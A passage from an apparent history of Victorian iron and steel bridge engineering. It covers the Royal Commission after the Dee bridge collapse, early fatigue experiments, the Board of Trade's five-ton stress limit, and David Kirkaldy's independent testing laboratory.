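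The Commission was not wholly independent of Stephenson, whose bridge had fallen. Hodgkinson had worked for him on the tubular bridges, and Pole, a sympathetic biographer, says that Stephenson's opinions and works made up the largest part of the information the Commission collected. But Stephenson had run more large experiments on iron bridges than almost anyone, so the Commission could hardly have left him out.

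Willis studied what happens when a weight rolls across a beam, and George Stokes, also of Cambridge, helped with the theory. James and Galton ran weights over iron bars at different speeds. A moving weight can strain a beam more than the same weight at rest. The beam sags under the moving weight, which then follows a curved path, like a car crossing a dip in the road. At the bottom, the beam has to push up with a force greater than the weight.

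A simplified calculation, which ignores vibration and the beam's own weight, gives the extra push as a fraction of the load:

extra push = 16 × v² × s ÷ (g × l²)

Here v is the speed, s is the sag under the same load at rest, l is the span and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second per second. Using a speed of 30 miles an hour (44 feet per second) and a sag of 5 inches (0.417 feet) for the Dee bridge gives 16 × 44² × 0.417 ÷ (32.2 × 98²) = 0.04, or 4%. For a 9-foot bar with a sag of half an inch, the same speed gives about 50%.

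Speed therefore matters a great deal for a short, flexible bar and much less for a long girder. This is consistent with Simmons's finding that the surviving Dee girders did not sag more under a moving engine. It also suggests that the jury may have overemphasized the speed of trains, although the calculation leaves out the jolts from uneven rails and the pounding of the engine, both of which Robertson thought important.

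The Commission concluded that bridges should be somewhat stronger to allow for moving loads, and that a heavy structure resists shocks better than a light one. The military handbook turned the Commission's results into a rule for engineers to reduce the greatest permitted load in proportion to the extra sag at speed. For example, if a moving train makes a bridge sag a quarter more than a stationary one, a limit of 10 tons becomes 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8 tons.

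### The cam experiments

James and Galton also tested how repeated loading affects iron. A steam engine turned a cam, a wheel of irregular shape, which pushed a bar down and let it spring back four to seven times a minute. One cam shook the bar as it bent, while another, the "step cam", pressed the bar down to the full depth and then released it suddenly. The experimenters first found the steady load that broke similar bars, then set the cams to bend the test bars as far as a third or a half of that load would. Fairbairn reports the results for cast iron.

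| Cam | Bent as far as by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking | one-third of breaking weight | three bars survived 10,000 depressions |
| Shaking | one-half of breaking weight | one bar broke after 28,602; one survived 30,000 |
| Step | one-third of breaking weight | three bars survived 10,000; one broke after 51,538; one survived 100,000 |
| Step | one-half of breaking weight | three bars broke after 490, 617 and 900 |

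The surviving bars appeared to be as strong as new ones when the experimenters later broke them with a steady load. Velez's summary that cast iron tended to fail after fewer than 900 cycles is true only of the last row. At a third of the breaking weight, most bars showed no damage.

The experiments did not establish a safe limit. Fairbairn quotes the conclusion that iron bars "will scarcely bear" repeated application of a third of their breaking weight without injury, which seems fair given that one bar broke after 51,538 depressions. A bridge carrying ten trains a day would reach that number in about 14 years. Thirteen bars were also very few for a material as variable as cast iron. Even at seven strokes a minute, 100,000 depressions took about ten days of continuous running.

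Wrought iron did much better. One bar, 2 inches square and 9 feet between its supports, kept a bend of only 0.015 inches after 100,000 depressions at about five-ninths of the strain that had permanently damaged a similar bar. A small riveted box girder took 43,370 applications of a 3,752-pound load with no visible effect on the rivets. Wrought iron also gave some warning when overloaded. After 300 depressions of 2 inches each, a bar kept a bend of 1.08 inches, which an inspector could see.

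These results undermine Stephenson's best argument at the inquest, that months of uninterrupted traffic had shown the bridge was sound. The bar that broke on its 490th depression had withstood the previous 489. The proof load of October 1846 had the same weakness, because a single crossing by three trains is little evidence that a bridge can carry a thousand trains one after another.

If six trains a day was typical, about 1,200 crossed the bridge in the roughly 200 days it was open. Each girder carried between 600 and 1,200 of them, depending on how the trains were divided between the two tracks. That is close to the number of loadings that broke the three bars that failed soonest. But on Robertson's figures the bridge carried about 37% of its breaking weight before the ballast was added, not 50%, and part of that was the constant weight of the platform. This rough comparison therefore makes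 fatigue plausible but does not prove it.

The Commission did not reach a modern understanding of fatigue. Petroski quotes its description of "a peculiar crystalline fracture" in broken beams. This description helped sustain the theory that iron crystallises in use.

### A factor of six

At the inquest, Robertson had said that the established limit for a working load was a third or a quarter of the breaking weight, a factor of safety of 3 or 4. The Commission asked leading engineers what the factor should be. Their answers ranged from 3 to 7, and the Commission chose 6, according to a 2015 engineering lecture transcribed in *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*. Pole's summary of the report gives the same factor, with a recommendation that the greatest load should never exceed one-sixth of the steady weight that would break the beam when placed at its centre.

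The limit of one-sixth looks reasonable given the cam experiments. If cast iron can barely tolerate repeated loads of a third of its breaking weight, this limit leaves a safety factor of two for hidden flaws, speed and heavier engines. To carry Robertson's 54 tons with a factor of six, a pair of girders in the Dee bridge would have needed a breaking weight of about 325 tons, nearly three times his estimate of 112.

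Accounts differ on when the Commission reported. Pole says it reported at the end of July 1848, after nearly a year of work. Hodgkinson, who sat on the Commission, dates the report to 1849 in *Experimental Researches on the Strength of Pillars of Cast Iron*, and Petroski gives the same year. Pole's date is probably a year too early, in which case the work took about 23 months.

### Brunel's objection

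Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, did not think the Commission should exist. According to his son, he called it the commission for stopping further improvements in bridge building. When it asked for his evidence, he replied in March 1848 with a long letter opposing the inquiry.

Brunel argued that an official inquiry would give hasty opinions the same authority as careful judgements, and that any conditions it set would turn "the prejudices or errors of today" into law. He thought leading engineers were too busy to keep fighting such rules and would give up trying to improve on them, while an incompetent engineer could follow the rules and still make a gross blunder. His example was cast iron, which was treacherous in 1848. Better methods might one day make it more reliable than wrought iron, because a founder could cast it in large, uniform pieces. Meanwhile,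 he trusted public opinion and competition between engineers to keep bridges safe.

Stephenson took a milder position. He told the Commission that a collection of facts would be very useful, but that binding engineers to conclusions drawn from them would "hamper the profession very much".

The best evidence for Brunel's view is in the Commission's own report. The Commission declined to give an opinion on wrought-iron plate girders, saying that nobody yet knew how they would withstand vibration and changes of temperature. These girders were the best available replacement for the type that had failed, and within a few years engineers were using them widely. If the law had allowed only proven designs in 1849, engineers could not have used them. Fairbairn later complained, much as Brunel had, about the Board of Trade's limit of five tons per square inch for wrought iron, because a badly proportioned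 girder could meet the limit and still be weak.

But the record also counts heavily against him. Competition and public opinion had not stopped engineers from building or starting more than a hundred bridges on the trussed principle, and three leading engineers had defended the fallen bridge at the inquest. Competition also worked badly afterwards, because cheap bridges won orders and buyers could not easily see how strong they were. Fairbairn describes contractors bidding for wrought-iron bridges by weight, using bad iron and poor workmanship, and building some that would have failed at little more than double their permanent load.

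Brunel's hope for cast iron also came to nothing. In April 1849 he himself wrote that cast-iron girders were "always giving trouble" and that he avoided them when he could. When he needed them, he specified the mixture of iron and supervised the casting. Those precautions protected his own bridges but not those of engineers who bought ordinary castings.

Brunel may also have had a practical reason to resist a high factor of safety. Fairbairn believed that Brunel was prepared to load wrought-iron bridges to a third or two-fifths of their breaking weight, a factor of 3 or 2.5. The Commission's factor of 6 would have required bridges at least twice as strong.

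Brunel's argument is strong against rules that prescribe a shape or a material, but much weaker against a required margin of strength, because an engineer can still try something new by showing that it is strong enough. Stephenson and Fairbairn had just done this for the Conway and Britannia tubes.

### Props and recommendations

Without waiting for the Royal Commission, the railway commissioners sent a circular to every company on 23 June 1847, six days after the inquest closed. They asked each company for details of its iron bridges and urged it to strengthen any doubtful ones and run trains over them slowly in the meantime. These were only requests. Strutt told the Commons that the commissioners could investigate and make recommendations after an accident, but he mentioned no power to compel a company to act.

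Companies did act, at least in the cases on record. Thorpe, in *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary papers*, describes how the similar bridge over the Ouse at York was propped, and the pockets that held the props are still visible in its abutments. At the Dee, timber supports divided each long span into three lengths of about 30 feet. In March 1848 Simmons tested the propped bridge with heavily loaded trains, each pulled by two locomotives, at up to 40 miles an hour. The largest sag was three-sixteenths of an inch. The Chester Chronicle said the bridge was now really a wooden one, burdened with the useless weight of its old girders. The railway did not replace the bridge with wrought iron until 1870 and 1871.

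Stephenson also added solid pieces of cast iron along the tops of other trussed girders to resist the inward pull of the bars. He included them in the last large trussed girders, which had spans of 96 feet and were built for a railway across the Arno in Italy in 1847. The type then disappeared, partly because of the collapse, but engineers had already begun turning to a replacement. Stephenson had ordered the Chalk Farm bridge, which was of the new type, in July 1846, ten months before the accident. Fairbairn completed two more in Lancashire in July 1847, too soon after the collapse to have been prompted by it.

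The Commission's report gave engineers better data and a recommended factor of safety, but they were not required to use either. The Commission called for "the greatest skill and caution" with trussed girders but did not condemn them outright. It complained that railway engineering lacked uniform practice in many important matters, yet agreed with Stephenson that legislation on the forms and proportions of iron bridges would be "highly inexpedient". Railway companies therefore remained free to put plain cast-iron girders under their trains, and such girders were still breaking more than forty years later.

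## The five-ton limit and the tests of repeated loading, 1850 to 1877

The Royal Commission had advised against binding rules, but in the winter of 1849 to 1850 a government inspector kept a new bridge closed because of a limit on stress, set in tons per square inch. John Fowler had designed the bridge, a railway viaduct over the Trent at Torksey. It had two spans of 130 feet and wrought-iron box girders from Fairbairn's works. According to the magazine Rail Engineer, Captain Simmons, who had investigated the Dee collapse, inspected it on 21 December 1849. He put two locomotives on each track above one span, measured a sag of nearly 1¼ inches, and refused to let the line open.

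Fowler replied that Simmons had taken the four locomotives to weigh 80 tons when they weighed 148. Simmons redid his calculations and kept to his decision. When Fowler asked what would satisfy him, Simmons answered that a load of 400 tons on one span, including the span's own weight of 164 tons, should not put a stress of more than 5 tons per square inch on the top plate.

The girders ran unbroken across the central pier, but Simmons had treated the two spans as separate beams. A plank across three trestles sags less than two short planks laid end to end, because the part over the middle trestle bends the other way. Charles Wild and William Pole, one by experiment and the other by calculation, found that each 130-foot span behaved like a separate beam of about 108 feet. Under an evenly spread load, the stress in a beam varies with the square of its length, so the stress was about (108 ÷ 130)²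 = 0.69 of what Simmons expected. That put the top plate at about 4.6 tons per square inch, within his limit, and the line opened after a four-month delay.

The limit was reasonable, but Simmons had applied it to an incorrect model of the bridge. The secretary of the Institution of Civil Engineers called the closure "arbitrary", with some justification, since an engineer could not know in advance what an inspector would accept. According to Grace's Guide's *Torksey Viaduct*, another inspector had approved a similar bridge by Fowler, with longer spans, in 1848.

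### The Spey bridge and the circular of 1859

The Board of Trade, the government department that by then inspected new railways, put the limit in writing in 1859. A circular from Captain Galton, who had helped to run the Commission's cam tests, gave 5 tons per square inch as the greatest stress for wrought-iron bridges. Captain Tyler, the inspector in a dispute over one of Fairbairn's bridges, a single 230-foot span over the river Spey in Scotland, wrote that he had received the circular on 30 March 1859. The Board printed the letters with its railway report for 1858.

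The circular came nearly twelve years after the Dee bridge fell, and nothing in the letters links it to that accident or any other. Tyler wrote that it only set down what most engineers already did. The designers of a viaduct over the Boyne in Ireland, with a span of about 260 feet, had already kept to the 5-ton limit. The Board seems to have required all engineers to do what careful ones were already doing.

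Fairbairn believed that his Spey bridge had a factor of safety of nearly 6. Tyler made it 3.1 from the same figures. Both began with Fairbairn's estimate that a load of 2,482 tons, spread along the bridge, would break it. Fairbairn first took away the 450 tons of the bridge and its track, then divided what remained by 345 tons of trains:

(2,482 − 450) ÷ 345 = 5.9

Tyler divided the whole breaking load by everything that the bridge had to hold up:

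2,482 ÷ (450 + 345) = 3.1

Tyler had the better argument. He pointed out that a bridge needs a margin even to carry its own weight, and that Fairbairn's method leaves a smaller margin as spans get longer. For example, suppose a very long bridge weighs 1,000 tons and carries 100 tons of trains. Under Fairbairn's method, it would need a breaking load of only 1,000 + 6 × 100 = 1,600 tons. But the bridge carries 1,100 tons whenever it is fully loaded, so its factor of safety is only about 1.45.

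Tyler also thought the estimate of 2,482 tons was too high. Fairbairn had counted strips of iron that did not run continuously along the girder, measured the girder's depth generously, and assumed the iron was stronger than his own tests showed on average. Correcting for these lowered the factor to 2.4. The stress came to 7.9 tons per square inch on the full cross-section, or 10.2 after Tyler deducted the rivet holes.

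In April 1859, Tyler covered both tracks with engines and loaded wagons weighing 408 tons. The bridge held, so an inspector checking only for that would have passed it. But the girders stayed half an inch lower after the trains left, and about an inch lower after further tests with 52 tons of rails added. Tyler took this as a sign that the load had strained the iron beyond its elastic limit, the stress up to which metal springs back to its original shape. He had already raised objections from the drawings the previous autumn, before the girders were finished. This was a considerable change from 1847, when the railway commissioners had said that their officers had no real control over design.

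Fairbairn complained that Tyler had criticised the bridge before seeing it, and invited him to stay in Manchester for a few days to settle the margin. Tyler declined but offered to discuss the bridge in London. Fairbairn wrote in May 1859 that he had learned of the Board's different standard only from Tyler's report. He warned that if Tyler was right, the country should expect "a serious amount of casualties" from bridges already standing. He then agreed to add enough metal to bring the girders within the limit.

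The Board had only a narrow power to postpone the opening of a line, by a month at a time, if an inspector reported danger "by reason of the incompleteness of the works". Tyler therefore had to use those words about a bridge that its builders considered complete. The railway company had been running trains over it for months anyway and owed a penalty of £20 for each day, but the Board did not prosecute once the directors promised to strengthen the girders. After a line opened, the company alone was responsible for maintaining its bridges, and a minister was still telling Parliament this in 1910 (Hansard, 1910).

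The 5-ton limit also did not cover cast iron. On the same railway, Tyler passed cast-iron bridges with spans of up to 31 feet because calculations showed they were strong enough. The general policy was still to leave safety to the companies. Galton noted in *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* (1859) that a parliamentary committee on railway accidents had just come to that view.

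### Where the figure of five came from

Fairbairn wrote in 1864 that the principle behind the limit "does not appear". He had asked the Board for it, but the Board only restated the requirement. Yet later in the same paper he traced the formula for the limit to his own experiments on the large model tube at Millwall. These statements are easier to reconcile if the formula and the figure of 5 have separate origins.

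The formula gives the stress in the bottom of a beam with a weight at its middle:

S = l × w ÷ (4 × a × d)

Here S is the stress in tons per square inch, l is the span in inches, w is the weight in tons, a is the area of the bottom flange in square inches and d is the depth of the beam in inches. Each support pushes up with half the weight, w ÷ 2, at a distance of l ÷ 2 from the middle, so the turning effect at the middle is w × l ÷ 4. The bottom flange resists this with a pull of S × a, acting with leverage d. Setting S × a × d equal to w × l ÷ 4 gives the formula.

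If the iron breaks at 20 tons per square inch, putting S = 20 gives the breaking weight:

W = 80 × a × d ÷ l

Fairbairn's constant of 80, which he took from the Millwall tube, is four times a strength of 20 tons, and the Board's five-ton limit is a quarter of that strength. Tyler likewise explained the limit as a requirement that a bridge could support about four times its total load. The 20-ton figure came from the model tube, and the factor of four was probably customary.

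Even 20 tons per square inch was on the high side. The bottom of the model tube failed in three tests, at 16.6, 19 and 20.3 tons per square inch. Clark, Stephenson's assistant, used the average, 18.6, which gives the 5-ton limit a safety factor of 3.7. The weakest result gives 3.3.

William Pole, who had helped rescue the Torksey viaduct, refereed Fairbairn's paper for the Royal Society. In *Referee's report by William Pole*, he found the passages on the Board interesting but unsuited to a scientific journal, and suggested printing only the experimental details. Fairbairn's complaints still appeared in print.

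### The beam at the water-wheel

The experiments were Fairbairn's main contribution. The Board had asked him to find out whether a constantly changing load weakens a wrought-iron girder, and it helped pay for the work. He began on 21 March 1860, less than a year after losing the argument over the Spey.

He built a riveted beam from "moderately good" iron to represent a bridge of doubtful strength. The beam was 16 inches deep, with 20 feet between its supports. A long lever carrying weights hung from the bottom of the beam. A water-wheel lifted the end of the lever to take the load off, then lowered it so that the weights hung trembling on the beam for a few seconds. The machine did this seven or eight times a minute, day and night, and a counter kept the total.

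The bottom flange had an area of 2.4 square inches. With 2.96 tons at the middle, the stress was therefore

S = 240 × 2.96 ÷ (4 × 2.4 × 16) = 4.62 tons per square inch

just inside the Board's limit. By the same formula, the beam would break under a steady load of 12.8 tons.

| Beam | Load at middle | Stress in bottom | Changes of load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.96 tons | 4.62 tons per sq. in. | 596,790 | no visible change |
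| New | 3.50 tons | 5.46 | 403,210 | no visible change |
| New | 4.68 tons | 7.31 | 5,175 | broke near the middle |
| Repaired | 4.68 tons | 7.31 | 158, by accident | took a large permanent bend |
| Repaired | 3.58 tons | 5.59 | 25,742 | held |
| Repaired | 2.96 tons | 4.62 | 3,124,100 | permanent bend of 0.01 inch, which stopped growing |
| Repaired | 4.00 tons | 6.25 | 313,000 | broke beside the patch |

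After a million changes of load with no visible harm, the beam broke within about eleven hours at the higher load. Fairbairn replaced the broken angle-irons, riveted a patch over the torn plate and restarted the test. Someone started the machine by mistake, putting the beam through 158 changes at full load. The beam broke again on 9 January 1862.

Fairbairn concluded that 5 tons per square inch was "an ample standard of strength". He was right for a single steady load, under which the iron broke at 20 tons per square inch, a safety factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4. But a bridge carries trains repeatedly, and under repeated loading the repaired beam broke at 6.25 tons per square inch, a factor of only 6.25 ÷ 5 = 1.25. An inspector who relied on the factor of 4 would have greatly overestimated the safety margin of a bridge loaded to the limit.

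The figure of 1.25 is also uncertain because it comes from one beam, which had already broken once, taken a permanent bend after the repair and then carried more than three million loads. The second break was next to the patch, where the repair may have concentrated the stress. A new beam might have lasted much longer at 6.25 tons. The quick first failure at 7.31 tons may be misleading too, since the million lighter loads before it could have done hidden damage. Fairbairn suspected damage of this kind in the repaired beam. He could have settled the matter by breaking a new beam at each load, but testing a single beam had taken nearly two years.

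The static strength of 12.8 tons was also a calculation. Fairbairn never broke an identical new beam with a steady load, and elsewhere in the paper he put the strength at 12 tons. He did not deduct the rivet holes from the cross-sectional area, so the iron between the holes bore more than 4.62 tons per square inch. An engineer who deducted the holes before applying the limit would therefore have built a stronger girder than Fairbairn's.

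More boldly, Fairbairn estimated that a bridge loaded 100 times a day to a quarter of its breaking weight would last 328 years, which assumes 12 million changes of load. His beam had borne 3.7 million at that level, enough for about 102 years, and had fractured and been repaired along the way. At a third of the breaking weight, the repaired beam's 313,000 changes amount to less than nine years of traffic. Whatever the exact figures, Fairbairn had shown that a modest increase in load could shorten a beam's life from generations to a few years.

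### Wöhler's rotating bars

August Wöhler, an engineer with a Prussian railway, ran the larger programme of tests needed to answer the question. The encyclopedia entry *Wöhler, August* lists his papers of 1866 and 1870 and places the tests at the railway's central workshop in Frankfurt an der Oder. Axles were the obvious place to start because they are loaded so often. A wheel 3 feet across turns about 560 times in a mile, and each turn bends the axle back and forth once. An axle that runs 100 miles a day therefore goes through a million cycles in 18 days, while a bridge would take 27 years at Fairbairn's rate of 100 loadings a day.

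In Wöhler's best-known arrangement, a machine turned a bar while a steady force bent it. One side of the bar was in tension and the other in compression, and the two sides changed places every half turn. Apart from any flaws, every point on the surface went through the same cycle of stress, as it does on a running axle. The machine needed no lever to lift and drop a weight, so it could go through cycles much faster than Fairbairn's.

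Wöhler tested many similar bars at different stresses and counted the turns until each one broke. Engineers now plot such results as a curve, with stress on the vertical axis and the number of cycles to failure on the horizontal axis. Fairbairn's beam gives a rough idea of its shape. At 7.31 tons per square inch the beam broke after 5,175 changes of load. At 6.25 tons, about 15% less, it lasted some 60 times as long, and at 4.62 tons it did not break. For iron and steel, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The stress at which it flattens is called the endurance limit. Below that limit the metal appears to survive any number of cycles, though no test can run long enough to confirm this.

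According to *History of Fatigue Testing*, by the testing firm WMT&R, Wöhler showed that fatigue cracks start at surface flaws and grow until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. In 1870 he concluded that the range of the stress matters more than its peak. A bar that alternates between 5 tons of tension and 5 tons of compression has a range of 10 tons, so it is more likely to fail than one that varies between zero and 5 tons of tension, although both have the same peak.

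This exposed a weakness in the Board's rule, which limited total stress and so was strictest on long bridges, where fatigue was least likely. Much of the stress in a long bridge comes from its own weight and never changes. On Tyler's figures, the Spey girders bore 4.0 tons per square inch from their own weight and the track, and trains on both lines added 3.9. A very short bridge weighs little, so nearly all of its stress comes and goes with each train. At the 5-ton limit, that stress could vary by almost 5 tons, more than in the Spey bridge that Tyler refused. Heavy engines made this worse, since Tyler allowed more than 2 tons of train per foot on a span of 16 feet but only 1 ton per foot on a span of 230. There was still good reason to refuse the Spey bridge, because its girders had taken a permanent bend.

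Unwin wrote in *The Testing of Materials of Construction* (1888) that the Conway tubes safely reached 7 tons per square inch every day because trains were light compared with the tubes, but that 5 tons was too high for bridges of very short span. Machine parts that alternated between tension and compression often had to stay below 2 tons. Experiments since the 1840s had shown that varying loads break bars at between half and two-thirds of the steady load needed to break them. Fairbairn's repaired beam had failed at less than a third, perhaps because of its rivet holes and patch.

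Unwin also thought that much of the gap between the working stress and the breaking stress was there because repeated loading lowers the stress that metal can bear. Engineers commonly treated the gap as an allowance for accidents and mistakes, but he found it "incredible" that anyone needed allowances of 400% or more for that purpose alone. If he was right, a bridge built to a factor of safety of 4 had less than three-quarters of its strength in reserve.

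Engineers were slow to apply these results. Open University notes that the magazine *Engineering* had published Wöhler's work in English, and dates that work to 1867, yet the inquiry into the Tay Bridge collapse did not discuss fatigue in 1880. In 1888, eighteen years after Wöhler's paper of 1870, Unwin still gave 5 tons as the usual maximum for ordinary iron bridges. The old limit probably lasted because an inspector could check it with one line of arithmetic, whereas a limit based on range required separate calculations for the bridge and its traffic, and better data than most engineers had.

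### Steel without a number

The rule governed bridge practice and also influenced other structures, according to Chest of Books' *Working Stresses*, taken from a Victorian building handbook. But the rule gave a figure only for wrought iron, so an engineer designing a steel bridge had no official working stress. If an inspector held steel to 5 tons per square inch, the engineer could not use its extra strength.

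The same handbook, in Chest of Books' *Bearing Strength*, attributes the lack of steel structures in Britain to this gap. It adds that, as a result, nobody could draw conclusions from experience. The rule therefore prevented engineers from gathering evidence that might have justified changing it.

A committee of civil engineers tested steel between 1868 and 1870. The engineers Sir John Hawkshaw and William Barlow, and Colonel William Yolland, a railway inspector, later used the results to advise the Board. They found that ordinary commercial steel broke at 29 to 35 tons per square inch, and took 26 tons as a very safe figure. Dividing this by 4, as was done for iron, they recommended a limit of 6½ tons. They also insisted that the steel be tough and ductile, because a strong but brittle steel would bring back the dangers of cast iron.

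With a limit of 6½ tons instead of 5, a steel bar can carry the same load as an iron one with 23% less metal (5 ÷ 6.5 = 0.77). The saving is greater on a long span, because a lighter bridge has less weight of its own to carry. The Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890, was the first major structure in Britain made of steel and contains 53,000 tonnes of it, according to Network Rail's *The history of the Forth Bridge, Fife*. Fowler, one of its two designers, had argued with Simmons over the 5-ton limit at Torksey forty years earlier.

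How much harm the delay did depends on when steel became fit for bridges. Flickr's *Forth Rail Bridge*, a photograph caption and so a weak source for the date, states that the Board limited structural steel until 1877. It attributes the limit to the unpredictable strength of steel made by the Bessemer process, the first cheap way of making steel in bulk. The open-hearth process, which was slower but easier to control, was producing consistent steel by 1875. On that account the Board was only about two years late. The delay was seven years if counted from the end of the experiments in 1870, and eighteen if counted from the circular of 1859. For most of those eighteen years, though, a cautious engineer would have had good reason to avoid steel anyway, and its price was a further obstacle.

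The limit therefore did some harm, though probably not much, and the harm came less from having a limit than from the way the Board had written it. This is the period's best support for Brunel's fear that rules would freeze the knowledge of the day. But if the Board had limited the stress to a quarter of the metal's tested strength, steel would have qualified without a special committee. An inspector cannot apply that kind of rule, however, without trustworthy tests of the metal that actually goes into the bridge.

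## Kirkaldy's testing works and the study of broken surfaces, 1858 to 1944

From January 1866, an engineer who doubted a batch of iron could send samples to David Kirkaldy in Southwark, London, and pay him to break them. His business, which did not make iron or build bridges, was the world's first independent testing laboratory, according to *Kirkaldy Testing Works*, a page by Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers.

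*Facts not Opinions*, by Kirkaldy's Testing Works, the charity that now looks after the building, links the laboratory's origin to bridge disasters, citing the collapses at the Dee in 1847 and the Tay in 1879 as proof that engineers needed thorough testing. The Tay Bridge fell almost fourteen years after the laboratory opened, so it cannot have prompted the founding. The Dee collapse was early enough to have done so, but Kirkaldy began testing eleven years after it, in a shipbuilder's works and for a different reason.

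### An order for boilers

Kirkaldy was chief draughtsman at Robert Napier's works in Glasgow. In 1858, according to an obituary reprinted in *David Kirkaldy (1820-1897)* on Grace's Guide, Napier received orders for high-pressure boilers and ships' machinery that had to be light and strong. The firm proposed to make the boilers from "homogeneous metal", a mild steel cast in small crucibles, and the machinery from puddled steel, which was made in the same kind of furnace as wrought iron but retained more carbon. Both metals were new, and Napier's asked Kirkaldy to find out how good they were.

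The firm wanted only a few experiments, but Kirkaldy found them so interesting that he got permission to continue. He tested iron and steel from 13 April 1858 to 18 September 1861. He also tested plates for two armoured warships, the Black Prince and the Hector.

Kirkaldy published the results as a book in 1862. He found that plunging hot steel into oil made it stronger and tougher, whereas hardening it in water made it weaker, and he took out a provisional patent on the oil process. He also found that steel rivets which broke at 38½ tons per square inch when pulled lengthways gave way at only 28½ when the plates sliced them sideways. A designer who used the first figure for a riveted joint would have overestimated its strength by about a third.

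The immediate reason for the tests was that a customer wanted less weight and the firm did not know the two metals. Safety presumably mattered too, since high-pressure boilers could explode, but no accident appears in this account. Unwin also thought that new materials had forced engineers to use testing machines more. The historian Frances Robertson, in *David Kirkaldy (1820–1897) and his museum of destruction* (2013), gives more weight to disasters, and connects the Victorian preoccupation with testing to spectacular failures of railways, ships and bridges. Those failures may help to explain why clients later paid for tests, but not why Kirkaldy started testing.

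### The machine of 1865

Kirkaldy left Napier's at the end of 1861 and spent two and a half years working out what tests each material needed and how one machine could perform them all. He patented the design in 1863 and ordered the machine from Greenwood and Batley of Leeds in June 1864, at his own expense. The makers were so slow that he had it delivered unfinished in September 1865. The machine was 47 feet 7 inches long, weighed about 116 tons and could apply a load of about 440 tons.

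A tensile test on it went as follows:

1. The operator laid the sample horizontally in the frame, with one end connected to a hydraulic ram and the other to a set of levers.
2. Water under pressure entered the cylinder and drove the ram, which pulled on the sample.
3. The pull passed through the sample to the levers. The last lever carried a sliding weight, like the arm of an old-fashioned shop scale, and the operator wound the weight outwards to keep the lever balanced as the load grew.
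4. When the sample failed, the operator read the position of the weight on a scale and multiplied it by the size of the weight to find the load.

The main advantage of this arrangement was that it separated pulling the sample from measuring the force. In the lever machine at Sayn, the weights in the pan did both, so the pan sank as the iron stretched. In Kirkaldy's machine, the ram took up the stretch. The levers measured the force at the far end of the sample, so friction between the ram and its leather seal did not distort the result.

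The long frame could hold whole bridge links, columns and girders. This mattered because testing a small bar cut from the middle of a link does not show how strong the eye at its end is, where the pin goes through, or whether the link has a bad weld. According to Robertson, Kirkaldy refused to work with refined laboratory samples because real materials are not uniform. His tests of full-sized parts led to better shapes for link eyes and the ends of tie-rods. He also showed, against strong opposition, that punching holes in steel damages it and that builders should drill them instead.

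London chain makers had used testing machines since 1813, so one of Kirkaldy's obituaries gives him too much credit when it states that before 1866 there was "not a testing machine in existence, as we now understand the term". But the chain makers mostly applied a load that a good chain would survive. Kirkaldy offered tests to destruction as an everyday service, on almost any material, to anyone who would pay.

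### Reading a test

Kirkaldy recorded how far a metal stretched and how much it narrowed, as well as the load that broke it. A tool steel made by Turton and a bolt steel made by Krupp of Essen, in Prussia, show why. Both were in his first series, whose results Chest of Books reproduces. The table applies his figures to a hypothetical bar with a cross-section of 1 square inch and two marks scratched 10 inches apart.

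| | Turton's tool steel | Krupp's bolt steel |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest load | 59.0 tons | 41.8 tons |
| Distance between marks afterwards | 10.54 inches | 11.53 inches |
| Elongation | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Area at the break | 0.953 square inches | 0.660 square inches |
| Contraction of area | 4.7% | 34.0% |

Suppose the Krupp bar is in the Southwark machine with a sliding weight of 1,000 pounds. At the greatest load, the weight stands at 93.6 on the scale, so the load is 93,600 pounds, or 41.8 tons of 2,240 pounds each. The bar has an area of 1 square inch, so its strength is 41.8 tons per square inch. The operator then fits the broken halves together and measures 11.53 inches between the marks, an elongation of 15.3%. The metal has narrowed most at the break, where the area is now 0.66 square inches, a contraction of 34%.

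On strength alone, Turton's steel is 41% better. But it barely stretched before it snapped, so it would do badly in a bolt that has to take sudden shocks. Multiplying the strength by the elongation gives a rough idea of the energy needed to break each cubic inch:

Turton: 59.0 × 0.054 = 3.2 inch-tons

Krupp: 41.8 × 0.153 = 6.4 inch-tons

Both figures are too high because the load is below its maximum for part of the stretch. Even so, the weaker steel probably absorbs about twice as much energy before it breaks.

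Kirkaldy concluded that strength alone did not indicate quality. High strength could come from excellent iron or from iron that was merely hard and unyielding, and low strength from coarse iron or from iron that was very fine but soft. He thought the contraction of area, which earlier experimenters had mostly ignored, was essential for telling these cases apart. Elongation alone would not always distinguish between metals. A tool steel made by Bessemer stretched by 5.5%, almost the same as Turton's, but its area contracted by 22.3%, compared with 4.7% for Turton's.

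Engineers also defined strength oddly, as the peak load divided by the bar's original cross-sectional area. Unwin pointed out that a ductile bar narrows quickly after the load peaks, then breaks at a load 10 or 20% lower. The definition did no harm as long as everyone calculated strength the same way.

### Clients and contracts

Before Kirkaldy, most engineers judged iron by eye, by how it behaved under the hammer, or by a proof load. They made everything thicker in case some of the iron was bad. Kirkaldy repeatedly pointed out that this was wasteful. Suppose an engineer knows only that a type of iron breaks somewhere between 16 and 24 tons per square inch. To be safe, he has to assume 16. If tests show that his batch reliably withstands 22, he can use 27% less metal (16 ÷ 22 = 0.73), so a buyer could want tests purely to save money.

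Work came in as soon as the laboratory opened. Joseph Cubitt, who was building a railway bridge over the Thames at Blackfriars, sent Kirkaldy timber, cement, bricks and granite as well as iron. Krupp was one of the first clients and kept sending samples for years. City of London Engineering Hall of Fame's *David Kirkaldy (1820-1897)* also lists work for the Belgian Royal Gun Factory, the Swedish ironworks at Fagersta and Indian railways. According to the dates in Engineering Hall of Fame's *David Kirkaldy*, he tested materials for James Eads's steel bridge over the Mississippi at St Louis in 1869. The bridge opened in 1874, when British engineers still had no official working stress for steel. Private tests could give an engineer enough confidence to use a new metal before a regulator had approved a working stress for it.

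Kirkaldy moved to a larger, purpose-built works in Southwark Street in 1874, with the motto "Facts not Opinions" over the door. His income came from people with a stake in the results, either makers who hoped to advertise a good result or buyers who suspected a bad one. An obituary compares him to a judge who depended for his living on the parties to the case. The evidence suggests he did not give in to them. According to the same obituary, he often foresaw that acting on his principles would cost him a good deal of money. *The Engineer* thought he had probably been "the best hated man in London" at one time.

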